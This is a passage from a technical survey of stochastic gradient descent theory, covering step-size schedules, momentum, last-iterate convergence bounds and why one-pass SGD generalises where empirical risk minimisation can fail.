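Ge, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *The Step Decay Schedule*, asked whether shrinking steps can solve this without averaging. They considered all schedules of the form a/(b + t^c) with c between ½ and 1. For every κ there is a least-squares problem on which every such schedule, even with a and b tuned to a known T, gives the last iterate an excess risk of at least κds²/(64T) after T ≥ κ^(4/3) steps. This is κ/32 times the ERM's rate. Hodges and Lehmann's formula for steps c/t already showed this conflict between steep and flat directions. For the initial error along the flattest direction to decay, the steps must add up to at least about 1/μ. Under polynomial decay the last steps are not much smaller than the average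 one, so they are of order 1/(μT) up to logarithms, which is κ times too large for the steepest direction.

*Step decay* halves the step after every T/log T iterations, starting from 1/(2R²). The early steps are large enough to make up most of the sum, while the last ones are tiny. Each direction gets a phase in which the step is just large enough to forget earlier noise, and later phases hardly disturb it. The excess risk of the last iterate is at most

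2 exp(−T/(2κ log T log κ)) · Δ₀ + 4ds² log T/T.

The noise term is 8 log T times the ERM's rate, whatever the value of κ. Because of the constants, with T = 100,000 this term is smaller than the lower bound for polynomial decay only if κ exceeds about 3,000. In the worked example, the starting term alone exceeds the initial excess risk of 1, so the bound gives no information.

The experiments are more favourable. Ge and colleagues ran 160,000 steps on a two-parameter problem with curvatures 1 and 1/κ, for κ from 50 to 400, and tuned every schedule by grid search. The final error grew linearly with κ for steps that decayed like 1/t and 1/√t, but did not grow for step decay. They also trained a 44-layer neural network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset for 100 epochs, with ten random seeds per schedule and exponential decay as a smooth version of step decay:

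| Step size decays like | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.071 | 10.2% |
| 1/√t | 0.112 | 11.6% |
| Exponential | 0.005 | 7.6% |

The network's loss is not convex and SGD used momentum, so the theorem does not cover this result. With the polynomial schedules, long averages of the iterates tended to increase the test error, and averages over the last five epochs or fewer had little effect on it.

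Step decay requires knowing T in advance. After 33 epochs, a schedule tuned for 100 epochs had a test error of 14.4%, compared with 10.4% for one tuned for 33. After 100 epochs, their errors were 7.6% and 8.6% respectively. Ge and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. For any sequence of step sizes up to 1/(2R²), the last iterate is worse than the ERM's rate by a factor of order κ/log κ at infinitely many times.

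### What momentum can gain in one pass

Momentum leaves the σ²/n term unchanged, so it can only help by reducing the starting error faster. With additive noise, the starting error shrinks as it would with exact gradients, and momentum cuts the number of steps needed to make it negligible from order λ/μ to order √(λ/μ), up to logarithms, where λ is again the largest eigenvalue of H. Feature noise makes momentum less effective, because when an update overshoots due to one example's curvature, momentum carries the overshoot into later steps.

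The size of the gain depends on the *statistical condition number* κ̃, the smallest number for which E[‖x‖²_{H⁻¹}xxᵀ] is at most κ̃H. It does not change when the features are rescaled, and it is never larger than κ. *Accelerated SGD for Non-Strongly-Convex Least Squares* (2022) notes that it is also never smaller than d. To prove this lower bound, let z = H^(−½)x, so that E‖z‖² = d. The definition then gives E‖z‖⁴ ≤ κ̃d, and E‖z‖⁴ ≥ (E‖z‖²)² = d², so κ̃ ≥ d.

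*Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent For Least Squares Regression* (2017), by the same five researchers as the 2016 paper, introduced the first method to reach the ERM's rate, up to constants, from fewer examples than averaged SGD or streaming SVRG need. For a correct linear model, the number of examples needed to forget the start falls from order κ to order √(κκ̃), up to logarithms. Three cases show how much this depends on the features:

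- In the worked example κ̃ is 102, so √(κκ̃) is about 320 instead of 1,000.
- For the features of ±1 and ±0.01 in the previous section, the number falls from about 10,000 to about 140.
- For the two perpendicular unit vectors in the previous section, κ and κ̃ are both 10,000, and momentum gains nothing.

The 2017 paper left open whether momentum also helps when the model is wrong or the loss is not quadratic. *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction* (Chen, Ding and Fang, March 2026) showed that it does, for losses of the form ℓ(⟨x, w⟩, y) whose second derivative in the prediction varies by a factor of at most α. The logistic loss meets this condition only if predictions stay within a bounded range. Each round of the algorithm adds a quadratic penalty shaped by the covariance of the features, so that the round resembles linear regression with a wrong model. The algorithm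 uses momentum both within and between rounds.

Up to constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed to reach excess risk ε is

√(ακκ̃) + α²κ̃ + ασ*²/ε,

plus a term of order ε^(−1/3) for the error in the model. Here σ*² measures the gradient noise relative to the largest curvature the loss allows. For streaming SVRG without self-concordance, Chen and colleagues give α²κ + α²σ*²/ε. With α = 4 and the κ and κ̃ of the worked example, the part that does not depend on ε falls from 16,000 to about 2,300.

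Chen and colleagues also prove that if the only assumption on the loss is that its second derivative varies by at most a factor of α, no method can do better than order ασ*²/ε in the worst case, even with unlimited memory and computation. The factor α appears because the curvature at w* can be α times smaller than the largest curvature, in which case the ERM's σ² is larger by the same factor.

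## How good the last iterate is, 2012 to 2026

Most of the guarantees so far apply to an average of the iterates, but people who train models usually keep the final parameters. On least squares, step decay brings the last iterate to within a logarithmic factor of the ERM's rate. Guarantees for the last iterate are harder to prove for general convex losses. If the loss has kinks, a gradient step can increase it even without noise, so a low average loss over the run does not guarantee a low loss at the end.

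### Removing the logarithm under strong convexity

The bound for the average iterate on μ-strongly convex losses, G²(1 + log T)/(2μT), exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of order log T. In *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2011) showed that SGD reaches the 1/T rate on smooth problems, but that on some non-smooth ones the error of the plain average is of order log(T)/T.

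A one-dimensional example shows why. Let w lie between 0 and 1, and let the stochastic gradient be w + 1 plus a noise term of +2 or −2 with equal chance. Then P(w) = w + w²/2, which is smallest at w = 0. P has a positive slope there, so the edge of the set acts like a kink. With steps 1/t, the noise keeps pushing w above 0 by about the size of a step, and since w cannot go below 0, no negative errors cancel the positive ones. The expected excess risk of w(t) is about 1.2/t. The average of 1/t is about (log T)/T over all T steps, but 1.4/T over the second half of the run. After a million steps, the average of all iterates therefore has about ten times the excess risk of the average of the last half.

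Hazan and Kale removed the logarithm by restarting SGD from its own average, with smaller steps and longer runs each time. Rakhlin and colleagues left the algorithm alone and changed only the averaging step. Averaging the last half of the iterates is enough, but the user must either store them all or know T in order to start averaging at the right moment. Shamir and Zhang (2012), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization*, proposed a running average that gives later iterates more weight. Lacoste-Julien, Schmidt and Bach independently studied its simplest form,

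w̄(t) = (1 − 2/(t+1)) w̄(t−1) + (2/(t+1)) w(t),

in which the weight of w(t) is proportional to t. It needs no knowledge of T, and the proof is short. Write a(t) for E‖w(t) − w*‖², as before. With steps 2/(μ(t+1)), the usual inequality becomes

E[P(w(t))] − P(w*) ≤ (μ/4)[(t−1)a(t) − (t+1)a(t+1)] + G²/(μ(t+1)).

If we multiply the inequality for step t by t and sum over all steps, the terms t(t−1)a(t) and t(t+1)a(t+1) cancel between neighbouring steps. Dividing by the total weight T(T+1)/2 then bounds the excess risk by 2G²/(μ(T+1)). For a million steps, this bound is 3.7 times smaller than the one for the plain average.

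Shamir and Zhang trained support vector machines on three datasets with a version of averaging that gives late iterates more weight. It did about as well as averaging the last half of the iterates, and both clearly beat the plain average.

### Is averaging necessary?

In 2012 Shamir posed as an open problem whether SGD needs averaging on such losses, or whether the last iterate, which is simpler to return, is just as good. At the time, the best guarantee for the last iterate on strongly convex losses was of order 1/√T, and Shamir and Zhang knew of none for general convex losses.

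Their paper supplied both. With steps D/(G√t) on convex losses, where D is the diameter of the set, the last iterate satisfies

E[P(w(T))] − P(w*) ≤ 2DG(2 + log T)/√T.

With steps 1/(μt) on strongly convex losses the bound is 17G²(1 + log T)/(μT).

The usual proof tracks the distance from the iterates to w*, whereas Shamir and Zhang tracked the distance to one of the iterates, w(T−k). This shows that the mean risk over the last k + 1 iterates exceeds the risk of the oldest, w(T−k), by at most order DG/√T. Dropping the oldest iterate therefore raises the mean by at most 1/k of that bound. Dropping iterates one at a time until only the last remains raises the mean by at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … times the same bound, and this sum is about log T.

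Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Analyses for Non-Smooth Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the logarithm is unavoidable for these step sizes, even with exact gradients. Their loss is a maximum of linear functions in T dimensions, and the run starts at 0. Each step moves w along a coordinate it has not used before. All the linear functions that come into play later slope gently upwards along that coordinate, so the move raises the final loss. A move made j steps before the end adds about 1/(j√T), and these contributions again add up to order log T. The loss rises at every step, and after T steps it is at least

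log T/(32√T)

above the minimum, with G = 1 and a set of radius 1. Any average of the last k iterates is at least log(T/k)/(32√T) above it, so a tail average has to include a constant fraction of the run. For strongly convex losses the corresponding lower bound on the last iterate is log T/(4T).

In this example, the average of the iterates is guaranteed an error of 1/√T with a suitable constant step. Because its constant is small, the lower bound for the last iterate exceeds that only when log T is above 32, or T is above about 8 × 10¹³. The result settles the rate but is of little use for runs of realistic length. It also requires as many parameters as steps. *The Convergence Rate of SGD's Final Iterate* (2021) proves a penalty of order log d for d parameters when d is at most T, but this bound is weak for small d.

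### Steps that depend on T

These lower bounds apply to step sizes proportional to 1/√t and 1/t. *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal* (Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli, 2019) removed the logarithm with a different schedule, which requires knowing the run length T in advance. The step size is D/(G√T) for the first half of the run, half of that for the next quarter, a quarter of it for the next eighth, and so on.

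If one phase contains a point with low risk, the mean risk in the next phase exceeds that point's risk by at most order G² times the step size. The step size halves from one phase to the next, so the total increase is proportional to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which stays below 2, rather than to the harmonic sum. The last iterate has an expected excess risk of at most 15DG/√T. For strongly convex losses, a similar change to the steps 1/(μt) gives a bound of 130G²/(μT).

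Knowing T in advance does not remove the logarithm from the last iterate's guarantee if the steps stay constant. In *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, Zamani and Glineur (2023) computed the exact worst case for exact gradients. With DG = 1 and a million steps, the last iterate's error is at most about 0.0047 with the standard constant step and about 0.0021 with the best constant step. The logarithm appears in both bounds, but under a square root for the best step. Zamani and Glineur also found a method with shrinking steps whose last iterate has error at most DG/√(T+1), which equals the lower bound for all methods that combine past gradients.

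Defazio, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Linear Decay Learning Rate Schedules and Further Refinements*, proved the same for stochastic gradients. Their steps fall to zero along a straight line,

η(t) = (D/(G√T)) (1 − t/T),

and the last iterate satisfies E[P(w(T))] − P(w*) ≤ DG/√T, the bound that previously required averaging.

The reason is that linear decay performs the averaging implicitly. Take the gradients g(t) that SGD computes at its iterates w(t), and use them to drive a second sequence z with the constant step η = D/(G√T), starting from the same point:

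z(t+1) = z(t) − ηg(t).

Each move of w is the fraction 1 − t/T of the move of z. Adding up the moves gives

w(T) = (z(1) + … + z(T))/T.

The last iterate of one sequence is the average of the other. The gradients come from w(t) rather than z(t), so the proof needs one more step. Rearranging the definitions gives

z(t) = w(t) + Σ β(s)(w(t) − w(s)), with β(s) = T/((T−s)(T−s+1)),

where the sum runs over all s < t. Let Δ(t) be the expected excess risk of w(t). By convexity,

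E⟨g(t), z(t) − w*⟩ ≥ Δ(t) + Σ β(s)(Δ(t) − Δ(s)).

When we sum this over t = 1 to T, the terms in Δ(1), …, Δ(T−1) on the right cancel, leaving TΔ(T). The standard argument for constant steps bounds the sum on the left by DG√T. Dividing by T gives the result.

In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, constant steps of 0.01 over 10,000 tosses gave the average iterate an excess risk of about 0.009. The last iterate of the same run had about 0.004, because it isn't averaged with the early iterates, which are still far from the minimum. When the step size decays linearly, the last iterate's excess risk falls to roughly 0.00001. The worst-case bound for linear decay is 0.01, the same as for averaging, so on easy problems the last iterate can be far better than its guarantee.

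Defazio and colleagues also compared schedules on eight logistic-regression datasets, using the Adam optimiser instead of plain SGD. Linear decay did at least as well as the popular cosine schedule on all eight and better on two. Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Revisiting the Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods*, used linearly decaying steps to remove the logarithm for smooth losses as well, assuming the gradient noise has bounded variance.

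### When the stopping time is open

All these schedules fix T before the first step, and their steps are close to zero by the end, which makes it hard to continue the run. A schedule that does not depend on T, such as 1/√t, gives an *anytime* guarantee, which holds wherever the run stops. Jain and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that no anytime schedule can give the last iterate an error of smaller order than log T/√T, which would rule out 1/√T.

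In October 2026 Kornowski and Shamir proved the first claim and refuted the second. They showed that a simple sequence of step sizes gives the last iterate a rate of order DG√(log T/T) at every stopping time T, and that no fixed sequence does better at all stopping times, even with exact gradients.

For the lower bound, let G = 1 and let the set have diameter 2. Suppose a schedule guarantees an error of at most φ(t)/√t after t steps, where φ grows slowly. This guarantee implies three constraints on the step sizes.

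One is that no step can be large. A loss can have its minimum at 0, slope −1 to the left, and to the right an almost flat stretch followed by slope 1. The almost flat stretch can be so short that the earlier steps bring w exactly to 0. The loss has a kink there, so −1 is a valid gradient, and the next step moves w to the right by its full length η. If the run stops there, the error is almost η, so the step at time t can be at most φ(t)/√t.

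The sum of the step sizes must also be large enough. Let S be the sum of the first t step sizes. If SGD starts at w = 1 on the loss w²/(4S), the slope is so small that w is still at least 1/e after t steps, so the error is at least 1/(4e²S). S must therefore be at least √t/(4e²φ(t)).

The last constraint extends the construction of Harvey and colleagues to arbitrary steps. If N consecutive steps are each at most δ and add up to S, some stopping time among them has an error of at least

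S log(1 + S/(2δ)) / (64N(1 + δS)).

For the steps from T to 2T, this is roughly a constant times S(log T)/T. To keep the error below φ/√T, the step sizes in that block can add up to at most order φ√T/log T. Adding the bounds for the blocks that end at T, T/2, T/4 and so on gives the same order for the whole run.

The total must therefore be at least of order √T/φ and at most of order φ√T/log T. Both bounds can hold only if φ² is at least of order log T, which is the theorem. The constant in the proof is below 1/1,000, so the result, like the bound of Harvey and colleagues, establishes a rate but not a measurable gap.

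### A schedule that attains the anytime rate

The matching upper bound uses the steps

η(t) = D/(G√(t(1 + log t))),

which are slightly smaller than the usual D/(G√t). Kornowski and Shamir prove that for every T

E[P(w(T))] − P(w*) ≤ 3DG√((1 + log T)/T).

The proof refines the 2013 argument by Shamir and Zhang. Fix T, write η for η(T), and look only at the second half of the run, where every step lies between η and 2η. Let A(k) be the expected risk averaged over w(k), …, w(T), with each iterate weighted by its step size. The standard inequality, started at k = T/2 with w* as the reference point, gives

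A(T/2) − P(w*) ≤ D²/(ηT) + G²η.

Next take w(k) itself as the reference point. The initial distance is then zero, and only the noise term remains:

A(k) − E[P(w(k))] ≤ G²η.

Removing w(k) from the window therefore raises the weighted average by at most 2G²η/(T−k). Doing this repeatedly until only w(T) is left adds another harmonic sum, and in total

E[P(w(T))] − P(w*) ≤ D²/(ηT) + 2G²η(1 + log T).

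The logarithm now multiplies only the noise term. Making the steps smaller by a factor of √(1 + log T) raises the first term and lowers the noise term by that factor, which gives the theorem. The 2013 proof bounds the distance between iterates by D again for every window, so the logarithm multiplies both terms of its bound, and smaller steps could not have improved it.

The table compares the guarantees for T = 1,000,000 and DG = 1.

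| SGD returns | Steps | Must fix T? | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | D/(G√t), Shamir and Zhang | No | 0.032 |
| Last iterate | D/(G√(t(1 + log t))), Kornowski and Shamir | No | 0.012 |
| Last iterate | Halving phases, Jain and colleagues | Yes | 0.015 |
| Last iterate | Linear decay, Defazio and colleagues | Yes | 0.001 |
| Average | D/(G√t) | No | 0.002 |
| Average | Constant | Yes | 0.001 |

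The bound of Jain and colleagues has the better rate, but its constant of 15 makes it weaker than the anytime bound until T reaches about 26 billion. A user who does not know T can also keep a running average, which takes one extra vector of memory and has a bound one sixth of the best anytime bound for the last iterate.

Another option is to restart, running an optimal schedule for 1,000 steps, then one for 2,000, then 4,000, and so on. The last iterate is then within a constant factor of optimal at the end of each run, but these times become rarer as the runs lengthen. Kornowski and Shamir ask whether the good stopping times must be a vanishing fraction of all times for every schedule. They also leave open the strongly convex case, where the best anytime bound for the last iterate is still log T/T. Jain and colleagues gave partial evidence in 2019, showing that on strongly convex losses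 every anytime schedule is suboptimal at infinitely many times, either in expectation or in almost every run.

For gradient descent with exact gradients, not knowing T in advance can slow convergence by more than a logarithmic factor. On smooth convex losses, specially designed long steps reduce both the loss and the squared gradient norm at the rate T^(−1.271) when T is fixed in advance. *Lower Bounds for Anytime Acceleration of Gradient Descent* (Tsai, Fatkhullin and colleagues, 2026) proves that no anytime schedule can reduce the squared gradient norm faster than 1/T. For the loss, it rules out only rates faster than T^(−1.334), so not knowing T may also slow the decrease in loss, but this is unproved.

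### Smooth losses and examples that agree

The bounds above assume gradients of limited size, an assumption that fails for the squared loss on the whole space. Earlier results on smooth losses mostly assumed instead that a single constant bounds the variance of the gradient noise at every w. This also fails for the squared loss, because the noise grows with the distance from w*.

Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems*, needed only that the loss on every example is convex and L-smooth, with a finite mean squared gradient σ*² at the minimiser. (Attia and colleagues published a very similar result slightly earlier.) With the constant step 1/(2L√T), the last iterate satisfies

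E[P(w(T))] − P(w*) ≤ 18LD²/√T + 67σ*² log(T+1)/(2L√T),

where D is the distance from the start to w*. The proof relies on the inequality behind SVRG, by which the gradient noise at w is at most a multiple of σ*² plus a multiple of L times the excess risk at w. With LD² = σ*²/L = 1 and a million steps, the bound is about 0.48, so the constants are loose. Nobody has shown whether the logarithm is necessary here. Garrigos and colleagues conjecture that a better schedule removes it, as it does for Lipschitz losses.

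Their argument does not carry over directly to problems with constraints or penalties, because the gradient of the smooth part may not be zero at the solution. *Convergence Rate of the Last Iterate of Stochastic Proximal Algorithms* (Vaidyan, Friedlander and Alacaoglu, 2026) obtains the same rate for projected SGD and for penalised problems such as the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

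In the *interpolation* regime, all examples share a minimiser and σ* = 0, so there is no noise at w* and larger steps are safe. With the step 1/(4L log T), the general bound of Garrigos and colleagues gives a rate of (log T)/T. For LD² = 1 and a million steps, the bound is about 0.0002, compared with 0.018 for the step 1/(2L√T). But the user has to know that the examples share a minimiser, because if σ* is positive, the larger step leaves a noise term of about 3.4σ*²/L in the bound, which does not shrink as T grows. Garrigos and colleagues know of no SGD method that gets the fast rate under interpolation and the usual rate otherwise without an estimate of σ*².

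### What happens along a single run

The expected error can be small at every step without the error staying small along a single run. Suppose that at step t the loss has a 1/t chance of jumping by 0.1 for a moment. This adds only 0.1/t to the expected loss at step t. But the sum of 1/t is infinite, so if the jumps are independent, almost every run has infinitely many of them.

*Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (Ou, Paudice and Wang, November 2026) bounds the last iterate's error along almost every run when the stochastic gradients are only known to have a bounded second moment. The bound is about t^(−1/4) for convex losses with kinks. For smooth losses it is about t^(−1/3) if the gradient is zero at some minimiser, and t^(−1/4) if every minimiser lies on the edge of the constraint set with a nonzero gradient. Up to powers of log t, no steps that depend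 only on the past can do better in the worst case.

A rough calculation gives these exponents. With finite variance, the chance that the noise exceeds y can be almost as large as 1/y². With steps t^(−a), the chance that a single shock moves w by more than t^(−r) is then about t^(2r−2a). If these chances have a finite sum, which requires r < a − ½, only finitely many such shocks occur. The steps add up to order t^(1−a), so by the quadratic example in the anytime lower bound we cannot guarantee that the error falls faster than t^(−(1−a)). Near a kink, a displacement raises the loss in proportion to its size, so the two limits on the rate are a − ½ and 1 − a. They are equal at a = ¾, where both are ¼. If the loss is quadratic near its minimum, a displacement h raises it by only about h². The limits are then 2a − 1 and 1 − a, which are equal at a = ⅔, where both are ⅓.

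Liu and Yuan had already proved rates with exponents arbitrarily close to ⅓ for smooth losses, and *Convergence Rate for the Last Iterate of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes* (Hudiani, 2025) proved the same for SGD with constant momentum. The new lower bounds show that a better proof could not improve this exponent for plain SGD.

Averaging helps much more along individual runs than it does in expectation. On almost every run, a suitable weighted average converges at a rate arbitrarily close to t^(−1/2). After a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that rate gives 0.001, compared with 0.01 and 0.032 for the last iterate.

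The slow rates require heavy-tailed noise. For bounded noise and steps proportional to 1/√t, Harvey and colleagues proved that the last iterate's error is at most of order log T · log(1/β)/√T with probability at least 1 − β. With β = 1/T², the failure probabilities have a finite sum over T, so in almost every run the error eventually stays at most of order (log T)²/√T.

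## Why one pass generalises and further passes may not, 2009 to 2026

The one-pass theorems bound the risk P on new data because SGD chooses the parameters w(t) before it uses the example z_t. To get such a bound by minimising the training loss Pₙ, one must also show that a low Pₙ implies a low P. In *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues studied this question for any convex Lipschitz loss on a bounded set, a setting now known as stochastic convex optimisation. They found a problem that SGD learns but on which the empirical risk minimiser (ERM) fails.

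### A convex problem on which the ERM fails

Let w have d coordinates and length at most 1. Each example z is a list of d fair coin tosses, with zᵢ equal to 0 or 1, and the loss is the length of w after erasing every coordinate whose toss is 0:

ℓ(w; z) = √(Σ zᵢwᵢ²).

This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz, and its minimiser is w* = 0, where the loss is zero on every example. SGD's one-pass guarantee is 1/√n for any dimension d.

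A given coordinate is erased in all n examples with probability 2^(−n). If d = 2^n, this happens to at least one coordinate with probability at least 0.63. The unit vector along that coordinate has zero training loss, so it minimises the empirical risk. On a new example its loss is 1 half of the time, so its population risk is ½. With 20 examples, about a million parameters are enough for this failure. With infinitely many coordinates, the failure occurs at every sample size.

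Because w = 0 is also an ERM here, the failure could come from the choice among minimisers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ruled this out by adding 0.01 · Σ 2^(−i)(wᵢ − 1)² to the loss, which makes the minimiser unique. On a coordinate erased in every training example, only this term depends on wᵢ, and it pulls wᵢ towards 1. Without the limit on length, the minimiser would therefore have length at least 1, so within the ball it lies on the boundary. Every w of length 1 has a risk of at least ½, because the length left after erasing is at least its square, which averages ½. The risk at w = 0 is 0.01.

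### From 2^n parameters to 6n

This example needs exponentially more parameters than examples. With a million parameters it says nothing about training sets of more than 20 examples. In *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Feldman (2016) replaced the coordinates with a much larger set of directions. A ball in d dimensions has room for 2^(d/6) unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most ½. Each example is a random subset V of these vectors, which contains each one with probability ½, and the loss is

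max{½, largest ⟨v, w⟩ over v in V}.

At each vector u, the loss is 1 if V contains u and ½ otherwise, so P(u) = ¾. The minimum of P is ½, at w = 0. If n is at most d/6, then with probability above ½ some u belongs to none of the n subsets. An ERM can return this u because its training loss is ½, the lowest possible, but its excess risk is ¼. With a million parameters, this can happen with as many as 166,666 training examples.

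Computing this loss would take exponential time, but Feldman also gave a version based on error-correcting codes, with at most d/2 different loss functions, each computable in time proportional to d. Neither smoothness nor a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights prevents the failure. A smooth version has an excess risk of 1/128 under the same condition on n. If the losses have bounded values but no limit on their slope, the ERM can fail at every sample size with only two parameters.

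### How many examples the ERM needs

The standard argument for the ERM relies on *uniform convergence*, which means that Pₙ(w) is within ε of P(w) for every w at once. For 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball, this takes about d/ε² examples, and Feldman proved that this many are necessary. The same construction gave a lower bound of only d/ε for the ERM itself. *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) closed this gap by showing that, up to logarithms, every ERM reaches excess risk ε with d/ε + 1/ε² examples. Equivalently, its excess risk is at most order d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithms.

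Their proof uses the same quantity as the analysis of SVRG, the height h(w; z) of an example's loss above its tangent at w*. Suppose w* lies inside the ball, so that the gradient of P there is zero. The average of h over new examples then equals the excess risk of w. Since h lies between 0 and 4, its variance is small when its average is small. Telling an average of 2ε from one of ε therefore takes about 1/ε examples, rather than the 1/ε² it would take if the variance did not shrink with the average. The estimate has to hold over a grid of about (1/ε)^d points that covers the ball, which multiplies the number of examples by about d. The proof must also account for the gradient of the training loss at w*. This is an average of n independent vectors with mean zero, so its length is of order 1/√n in any dimension.

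The table compares the three requirements, without constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Examples for excess risk ε | With ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD succeeds | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Every ERM succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 10 million |
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 100 million |

The figure of 100 for SGD is exact, since its bound is DG/√n with D = G = 1. The constants in the ERM results leave a wide range for the number of examples needed. Feldman's proof shows that some ERM fails with up to 312,500 examples, while the theorem of Carmon and colleagues guarantees success with probability ¾ only from about 12 billion.

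SGD's advantage depends on convexity. Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* that all three requirements are of order d/ε² for Lipschitz losses that need not be convex. In that class, even the best possible method needs on the order of 100 million examples for the problem in the table.

### When every minimiser fails

In Feldman's problem w = 0 is still an ERM, and an algorithm that starts there may stay there. He left open whether a problem with dimension proportional to n could have a unique ERM that generalises poorly. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed one in dimension 6n. With probability at least ½, every w whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant. The loss is μ-strongly convex with μ = n^(−3/2),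 so the ERM is unique.

The tolerance matters because nobody minimises a loss exactly. In the 2009 example with a unique minimiser, some points whose training loss is exponentially close to the minimum, but not equal to it, still do well on new data. In the new example, every solution within the tolerance fails, and for a million examples the tolerance is about 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants. Bottou and Bousquet had argued that minimising the training loss to a precision far below the statistical error wastes computing time, and on this problem it also produces a solution that does badly on new data.

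For curvature μ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), Burla and Livni construct problems on which every near-exact minimiser has an excess risk of at least order 1/(μn^(3/2)). The known upper bound for the ERM is of order 1/(μn), which is larger by a factor of √n. Both bounds fall as μ increases.

### Stability

The upper bound 1/(μn) holds in any dimension, and its proof uses *algorithmic stability* instead of uniform convergence. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced algorithmic stability in its present form in 2002. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the algorithm's expected loss on any possible example by at most ε.

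A stable algorithm has a small generalisation gap. Suppose we train one model on the original training set and another after replacing zᵢ with a fresh draw. The second model has not seen zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ is the expected population risk. The first model's loss on zᵢ is one term of the training loss. By stability, the two expected losses differ by at most ε, and averaging over i shows that the expected gap is also at most ε.

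For the ERM of a μ-strongly convex loss, let ŵ and ŵ′ minimise the training loss on two sets that differ in one example. The two training losses differ in only one of n terms, so moving from ŵ to ŵ′ raises the first by at most (2G/n)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖. Strong convexity means that it rises by at least (μ/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖². Hence

‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖ ≤ 4G/(μn),

and the loss on any example changes by at most 4G²/(μn). This also bounds the expected excess risk, because the expected minimum of the training loss never exceeds P(w*).

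Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² makes a convex loss strongly convex. The penalty introduces a bias of order λD², and with λ of order G/(D√n) the total excess risk is of order DG/√n, as for SGD. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that regularisation is the decisive ingredient, rather than processing the examples one at a time. Limiting the length of w does not replace the penalty. In the problem with erased coordinates, where w* = 0, the limit would have to shrink to zero to help. If w* were a unit vector, the limit would have to be 1, and the learner is not told which case applies.

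### Stability of SGD on smooth losses

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) applied stability to SGD, which gave guarantees for any number of passes. They compared two runs of SGD that use the same random order on training sets differing in one example. While the two runs use the same example, a gradient step on a smooth convex loss with η ≤ 2/L cannot move their iterates further apart. Each step has a 1/n chance of using the example that differs, and then the distance grows by at most 2ηG. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, so the expected difference in loss is at most 2ηG²T/n. For the average of the iterates the bound is half of that, ηG²T/n.

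Adding the usual bound on the training loss gives

E[P(w̄)] − P(w*) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + ηG²T/n,

where D is the distance from the start to ŵ. With the best step size the right side is

(DG/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T).

This bound is 1.73 times the classical one-pass bound after one pass, and approaches 1.41 times it as the number of passes grows. Further passes therefore do not weaken the guarantee if the step size shrinks enough. For ten passes, the step size must be about 1/14 of the one-pass step D/(G√n). Over many passes, the step size times the number of steps, ηT, stays close to D√n/(1.41G).

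If the step size stays at D/(G√n) instead, the last term of the bound grows to K · DG/√n after K passes. For DG = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.02 after one pass and about 0.106 after ten. If the loss is strongly convex, a constant step size of at most 1/L keeps the generalisation gap below 2G²/(μn) for any number of steps.

Hardt and colleagues did not know whether momentum would preserve stability, and suspected that it might speed up training but worsen performance on new data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) shows that momentum does preserve stability for smooth convex losses. Once the number of steps T exceeds order n/(1 − β), where β is the fraction of the previous move that each step repeats, a step size proportional to 1/T gives an excess risk of order √(P(w*)/n), regardless of the number of passes. If P(w*) is below 1/n, the rate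 improves to 1/n.

### Stability with kinks

The proof for smooth losses breaks down at a kink. For the loss |w|, two runs just to the left and right of zero have slopes −1 and +1, and a step of size η moves them almost 2η apart. The inner-product argument still limits the damage. If both runs use the same example at w and w′, with slopes g and g′, then

‖(w − ηg) − (w′ − ηg′)‖² = ‖w − w′‖² − 2η⟨g − g′, w − w′⟩ + η²‖g − g′‖².

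The middle term cannot increase the distance, because the slopes of a convex function never decrease along the direction of travel. The last term is at most 4η²G². The squared distance therefore grows by at most 4η²G² per step, and after T steps the distance is of order ηG√T. Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar proved in 2020 that SGD is stable up to order

ηG²√T + ηG²T/n,

and that the new first term is unavoidable.

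With the step D/(G√n) and one pass, the first term of the stability bound equals DG, which is as large as the whole range of the loss, but the one-pass theorem still guarantees an excess risk of DG/√n. SGD can therefore be unstable and still do well on new data, as long as it uses each example once. The stability bound becomes useful only with far smaller steps and longer runs. With DG = 1, n² steps of size n^(−3/2) bring both the training error and the instability down to order 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, that takes 10,000 passes to reach roughly the accuracy that SGD with the larger step reaches after one.

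### Gradient descent on the full training set

Bassily and co-authors' bound also applies to ordinary gradient descent, which uses the whole training set in each step. Amir, Koren and Livni proved in 2021 that gradient descent really can overfit by as much as η√T. Their problem had exponentially many parameters. In 2024 Livni reduced the number to a multiple of n. For G = D = 1, the excess risk on such a problem is at least of order

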